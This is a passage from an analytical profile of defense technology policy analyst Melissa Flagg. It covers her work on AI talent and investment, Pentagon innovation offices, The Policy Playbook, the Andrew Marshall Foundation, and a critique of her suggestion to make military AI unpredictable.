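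Flagg also worked on several briefs about AI in the US. Olander and Flagg (2020), in *AI Hubs in the United States*, found that the San Francisco area had 27 percent of the country's AI workers but 52 percent of the $80.4 billion invested in American AI companies. They estimated that Chinese investors had put in about $1.9 billion since 2000, or 2.4 percent of the total, with almost three-quarters going to the San Francisco area. The estimate is rough because it counts only disclosed investments and assumes that every investor in a funding round paid the same amount. Flagg also co-wrote studies of job advertisements, which covered the people needed to put AI to use as well as those who invent it. In *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent Part II* (2020), Toney and Flagg reported that about 80 percent of AI-related advertisements from 2010 to 2019 asked for at least a bachelor's degree. Phinisee,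 Toney and Flagg (2021), in *AI and Industry*, compared the job market with media portrayals of AI, partly out of concern that hype could pull government money away from other sciences.

### Innovation tourism

In July 2021 Flagg turned her attention back to the Pentagon. About a third of the world's research money went to American defense in 1960. By 2019 that share had fallen to 3.1 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape*. The military therefore had to get much of its new technology from companies that mainly served other customers.

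The Pentagon had responded by opening offices to find such companies. The best known is the Defense Innovation Unit, which started in Silicon Valley in 2015. It looks for promising products, pays for a military prototype and helps the company qualify for larger contracts, usually within one or two years. By March 2021, 28 organizations were doing similar work. In *Ending Innovation Tourism*, Flagg and Corrigan (2021) compared them to tourists who visit a shop, buy a souvenir and move on, and a start-up can't survive on such small purchases.

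They blamed the Pentagon's structure and leaders more than the innovation offices. These offices belonged to the research side of the department, while other officials, with their own budgets and bosses, bought the ships, planes and tanks. Nobody on the buying side had to use what the offices found. Flagg's Army office near Boston had been in a similar position.

In fiscal 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit received $66.9 million, less than 0.03 percent of the about $248 billion the Pentagon had to develop and buy equipment. From fiscal 2016 to 2020 the department paid contractors $1.86 trillion. Five companies received about a third of it and 25 received more than half.

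These numbers show that the offices were small and that large contractors dominated. They don't show how much new technology reached the military, because a large contractor may pass some of its money to smaller firms. The offices published few details about that, so Flagg and Corrigan had to infer that few products had gone into large-scale use and that many of those were additions to existing equipment. They were probably right, and the unit's own director said it was "just scratching the surface."

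Flagg and Corrigan did not expect Congress to overhaul military purchasing within the decade, so they looked for changes the Pentagon could make under existing law. They recommended that it set clear goals and give companies a single place to apply. They also proposed that the innovation offices put what they learn about the market into a shared database. Purchasing officials would have to consult it when writing requirements, or explain in writing why they didn't use it. Finally, they wanted the Pentagon to help start-ups and big contractors work together through joint prize contests and similar programs, because small firms feared that the big ones would steal their ideas.

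The written explanation is the most important of these because it would put some pressure on the people who control the funding, but it could become one more form to fill in. Flagg and Corrigan's answer was to make cooperation count in performance reviews and promotions on both sides. This would need firm direction from senior leaders, as Flagg's proposals for laboratory hiring did.

### The case for a stronger federal lead

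Many people in Washington drew the opposite lesson from China's rise. The most prominent were the members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset as deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the US in AI within a decade. They wanted the government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, and to set up a White House council under the vice president to direct technology strategy.

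Others made similar arguments. CNAS (2021), the think tank where Flagg had been an adjunct fellow, called American policy disconnected and reactive and asked the government for a national technology strategy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Restore Federal Funding for Research and Development* argues on economic grounds that the government has to make the large, risky investments that lead to new discoveries because companies won't.

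Flagg's work partly answers this. A government that pays for about a fifth of the country's research can't direct the rest by changing its own budget. A strategy focused on beating China can also lead the US to cut itself off from people and ideas it needs. Flagg and Harris noted that about 60 percent of computer scientists and engineers with doctorates in the American workforce came from abroad, with the largest groups from India and China. Her suspicion of central plans applies here too. *America's Future Lies in Technical Alliances*, an early CSET essay that makes her case, refers to "embracing the inefficiencies stemming naturally from bottom-up creativity."

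The commission also wanted alliances, and Flagg and Harris called federal spending on basic research necessary but not sufficient. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the government should pick a list of technologies and organize the country around them. The Council on Foreign Relations has a good point here, because industry's 70 percent share is little guide to who will pay for research that may not make money for twenty years. Flagg's own proposal also needs more central direction than it first appears to. Governments negotiate alliances, and Flagg and Harris wrote that the US must know exactly what it wants from each partner, which someone in Washington would have to decide.

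China has gained ground since Flagg wrote the 2020 brief. By October 2023 it was publishing more journal papers than either the US or the European Union, and its research spending was close to the American level, according to Clarivate's *China's Research Landscape* (2023). In early 2025, Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering Research Security* said China may already have matched or passed the US in some fields. This makes allies more valuable to the US but also gives them more reason to work with China. Flagg and Harris had doubted that every ally would agree to cut research ties with Beijing. There was already evidence to support that doubt in June 2021, when Axios' *A new world order for science* (2021) reported that a growing share of China's papers had co-authors in Britain and Australia, while its collaboration with the US might be slowing.

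## Advising, consulting and directing a foundation, to 2026

Flagg left CSET's staff between July 2021 and November 2022. A podcast biography dated July 6, 2021, lists her as a senior fellow there. *Dr. Melissa Flagg*, a speaker biography DARPA posted for an event on November 15, 2022, lists CSET as a past job and gives her current work as a consulting firm and three advisory or research posts.

The 2021 biography mentions her firm, Flagg Consulting, in the past tense, so she had probably set it aside while she worked for the Army and CSET. By April 2022 she was also a visiting fellow at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center. The center publicized a podcast in which she talked about innovation tourism.

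She was back at CSET as a senior adviser by June 2023, when she co-wrote CSET's *The Policy Playbook*. She seems to have advised the center from outside, because CSET's one-page summary lists her firm's email address for her and Georgetown addresses for her two co-authors.

| Organization | Flagg's role | Earliest date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagg Consulting | Founder and president | 2017, with a probable break | Listed in July |
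| GeoTech Center, Atlantic Council | Non-resident fellow, then senior adviser | 2021 | Ended, date unknown |
| Perry World House | Visiting fellow, then non-resident senior adviser | April 2022 | Listed for academic year 2025–2026 |
| Acquisition Innovation Research Center | Research fellow | July 2022 | Listed in July |
| CSET | Senior adviser | June 2023 | Listed in June |
| Andrew W. Marshall Foundation | Adviser, then executive director | Director by November 2025 | Unclear |
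| Army Science Board | Board member | Unknown | Past service |

The Atlantic Council now describes in the past tense Flagg's role at its GeoTech Center, which works on technology and geopolitics. Perry World House lists the Army Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Army, among her past boards but gives no dates. DARPA's biography dates her time on an earlier board, the Air Force Studies Board, to 2014 and 2015, when she was at the MacArthur Foundation.

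Flagg's 2026 listings at Perry World House and CSET are weak evidence of how active she still was. Both pages probably reuse older text, since neither mentions the Marshall Foundation, which she was running in November 2025. The omission therefore doesn't show whether she still ran the foundation in 2026.

### A research center for the Pentagon's buyers

The Department of Defense set up the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC) in September 2020 to bring university researchers into the study of how it buys equipment, according to AIRC's *Innovative Approaches to Enduring Challenges*. Stevens Institute of Technology (2020), an engineering university in New Jersey, announced in November that it would lead the center. Researchers from other universities, including Virginia Tech, Purdue and Georgetown, do much of the center's work.

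The Pentagon pays for the center's research. An office with a problem writes a short statement of work, a researcher writes a proposal, and the office can fund the project without competitive bidding. The center's director must also report to Congress each year from within the office of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, the Pentagon's chief buyer (AIRC's *Annual Report for FY 2023 Extramural Acquisition Innovation and Research Activities* (2024)).

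AIRC's *Publications* list, which runs to April 2024, covers varied projects, including a competition in which 15 university teams worked on defense data, a prototype for tracking budgets with a blockchain, and a game for teaching contract negotiation. Flagg's name is on one report, which the center released in August 2022.

*The Nature of the Defense Innovation Problem* (Flagg, Nadolski and colleagues, 2022) examines why so little of the technology the Pentagon finds ends up in use, a question Flagg had left open in *Ending Innovation Tourism*. Two officials from the buying side of the department sponsored the work. A year earlier, Flagg had complained that nobody on that side was required to listen to the innovation offices.

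In the report, Flagg and her colleagues support her argument about global research by calculating the cost of restoring the 1960 balance of American research funding. In 1960 the federal government spent about twice as much on research as American industry did. In 2019 it spent $139 billion and industry spent $464 billion. Restoring the old ratio would require another $789 billion a year in federal spending, which is more than all American research spending in 2019. They calculated that the US would still account for only 58 percent of the world total, well below its share in 1960. But they added the new money only to the US total and not to the world total. The correct share is about 45 percent, which makes their case stronger.

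Since the Pentagon can't regain dominance by spending more, Flagg and her co-authors looked at how it handles technology that others have developed. Innovation offices tend to assume that a good product will get through requirements, budgeting and purchasing without help. Most don't, and officials call the gap between a working prototype and a funded program the "valley of death." Flagg had earlier treated products stalling there mainly as a failure. Here she and her co-authors wrote that the department should often celebrate it, because many impressive products wouldn't help win a war, and that it should record why it rejected each one.

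Flagg and her colleagues found that military laboratories and commands have no shared record of what they tried five or ten years ago, and that officers take what they know with them when they change posts. A record of why an idea failed would help the military tell when to try it again. Flagg and her colleagues give the example of advanced manufacturing. Its main patents date from the 1980s, but the military could do little with it until materials and computing improved.

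They recommended permanent units where soldiers would test equipment and tactics against a "red team," people who play the enemy and keep adapting. The units would record what they learned. Officers who did well there would need a real chance of becoming generals or admirals, or they would leave for private companies.

The report's evidence comes from anonymous conversations, mostly with Pentagon insiders. There were more than 25 according to the acknowledgments and about 20 according to the methods section. They are enough to show that people inside the department share the complaint, but they can't show that new units would fix it. In one of the report's success stories, an Army office delivered four prototype laser air-defense systems in 2022 by picking its own staff and avoiding the usual requirements process. But only one company's laser did well enough on the test range, and its costs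 "began to balloon" once it had no competitor.

Flagg and colleagues also suggested testing new policies in a simulator before imposing them on the whole department. By December 2022, researchers from five universities had completed a two-month study for the center of how to design such a "policy test laboratory" (AIRC). It isn't clear whether they got the idea from Flagg's report.

### Fifteen levers and three goals

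In *The Policy Playbook*, Flagg, Jack Corrigan and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, widened the complaint from the Pentagon to the whole government. Each agency, they wrote, uses the tools it knows and may undo the work of another. They sorted American technology and security policy under three goals:

1. Drive innovation, as the subsidies for chip factories in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act do.
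2. Slow down adversaries, as the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China do.
3. Make sure that people deploy new technology safely and in line with democratic values.

They then listed 15 "levers" for pursuing these goals. Nine, such as immigration policy, government purchasing and regulation, act directly. The other six, such as international coalitions and information sharing, make the direct ones work better or help officials choose among them.

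Their comparison of American and European AI rules in 2023 shows how the goals conflict. The European Union was writing technical standards to measure whether an AI system was accurate, robust and transparent. That served the third goal, but it could slow companies down or send them elsewhere. The US was spending heavily on AI research and mostly leaving safety to companies and the courts, which favored the first goal.

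Flagg and her co-authors thought both choices made sense. Most of the leading AI companies were American, so the US had more to gain from moving quickly. Europe gained less from early use of AI, and regulation gave it some influence over a technology in which it didn't lead. But they warned that moving quickly can cause problems later. For example, governments had let internet-connected household devices spread with little regard for security, and in 2022 they were still trying to add safety labels.

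Pursuing the second goal, slowing China, can set back the other two. Export controls on chips usually need allies' support to work, but they also raise tensions that can get in the way of shared safety standards and joint research.

The framework is better at finding such conflicts than at settling them. The three authors quote the business scholar Michael Porter's view that strategy means choosing what not to do, but they don't propose any choices themselves. Their chart marks purchasing and trade policy as serving all three goals, which won't help an official choose between contracts. Their most useful point is that the government has no good way to monitor how its policies affect one another, so it often can't tell when to change them.

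BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, made an audio version of the brief for its series of course readings (BlueDot Narrated's *The Policy Playbook*).

### Andrew Marshall's papers and his old office

Flagg advised the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation before she ran it, according to an undated biography from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Marshall led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. The office, which had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, compared the US with its rivals over the long term (CNAS (2025)).

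Flagg admires how Marshall worked. In her account, he could refuse to report to anyone but the defense secretary, and he used that freedom to find creative people and give them time. She likes a story that he preferred to pay people to spend 90 percent of a project getting the question right and 10 percent writing it up. She said his successor had a harder job because he had to keep proving that the office mattered (Montgomery and Flagg).

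She also thinks the office shared too little of what it learned. "Very few people know what happened in ONA," she said, though she accepted that Marshall cared more about developing people than about circulating reports. The New York Times (2025) quoted the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some of the office's studies went to only one or two readers.

At the foundation, Flagg has been using AI and other tools to digitize Marshall's papers (The Flat Hat). The work fits her earlier criticism that the Pentagon forgets what it learns. The papers come from Marshall's earlier years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works on security, so they can give background on his thinking but won't contain much about his four decades at the Pentagon.

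On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo reassigned its staff and canceled related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to fit the department's current priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

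The closure of the Office of Net Assessment alarmed many defense analysts. CNAS argued that the office's contrarian work had repeatedly changed American strategy. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warned that closing it would help China and make miscalculation more likely. In October Hegseth restored the office but downgraded it, according to a Washington Post headline cited in Wikipedia's *Office of Net Assessment*.

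That November, Flagg told her William and Mary audience that the episode didn't worry her, because defense secretaries have always differed over which offices to keep (The Flat Hat). The office was back by then, so it was easier to be calm. Her point is reasonable, but it doesn't address the office's downgrade. By her own account, Marshall's office worked because he answered only to the secretary and had time to think. If the new office has lost that access, it may not be able to do the same job.

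### Should the US make AI unpredictable?

Flagg discussed AI in an interview with Montgomery and Desch published on February 23, 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *The Future of Social Science & National Security*. She described a panel at the Naval Postgraduate School where an audience member said China was leading in AI and asked whether the Army should recruit AI specialists. She answered that he had let China set the terms, and asked, "Why not change the question?"

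Flagg thinks the main strength of the American military is its people, who train well and can adapt. She says China wants AI partly so that it doesn't have to trust its own people, which requires AI to be reliable and predictable. American troops, in her view, can cope with more uncertainty. "So, let's make AI unpredictable," she said, arguing that this would turn China's dependence on predictable machines into a weakness.

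Whether this is a good idea depends on who can't predict the AI. Suppose a group of armed drones chooses at random from a hundred routes that all avoid American troops. The enemy doesn't know where the drones will come from, but the commander knows every route is safe, and testers can check them all in advance. A drone that keeps learning in the field and picks targets in ways its operators can't foresee would also surprise the enemy, but it might kill the people it was supposed to protect.

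Flagg didn't say which kind she meant. Her remark about troops coping with unpredictability suggests she would accept some of it on the American side. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier work. *The Policy Playbook*, which she co-wrote and which was published eight months earlier, listed accuracy and robustness among the traits the US and its allies expected of safe AI. Researchers at her acquisition center had written in 2022 that the Pentagon needed new ways to test AI systems and make sure they work in combat (AIRC), and testing gets much harder when a system's behavior has no known limits.

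The narrower version has some support. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and colleagues at RAND, recommends that the US look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Neither deception nor mission command requires a weapon that behaves in ways its own side doesn't expect. Deception requires surprising the enemy, and mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, which relies on the skilled people Flagg wants to build on.

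Her premise about China is weaker. She introduced it as "a story" and gave no evidence for it, and the Chinese military could also use AI for deception. She also said the US should ignore what China is doing while exploiting its approach as a vulnerability, but finding a weakness in Chinese military AI means studying it closely. Her advice makes more sense as a warning against copying China. She and her co-authors had made a milder version of the point in 2022, writing that the military had little training in what AI is and little feedback on which uses would suit its culture.

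### AI and the humanities

Flagg's belief that people matter most in war also shapes her view of the social sciences. In the Stimson interview she called war a deeply human activity and complained that physicists and electrical engineers dominate the Pentagon's research leadership. She said they tend to treat anything about people as medicine and leave it to someone else. She admitted sharing some of this bias. As a physical scientist, she still doesn't see how a case study can give her objective information, so she tries to work with people who know more about such methods.

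At William and Mary in November 2025, Flagg said she hated seeing the liberal arts and the sciences set against each other, and that AI, ironically, would help change that. She expects it to make room for sociologists, anthropologists and historians, who can "help us understand what it is that makes us human" (The Flat Hat).

This is more a hope than a forecast, since she didn't explain who would hire them or why. AI could just as easily take over some of the work they do now. Her foundation's project illustrates how either might happen. Software can make Marshall's papers searchable, which saves a historian months in an archive, but someone still has to work out what he meant and whether he was right. She gave the students more practical advice, telling them to learn one field well and be good at explaining it, but not to sell themselves only as communicators.
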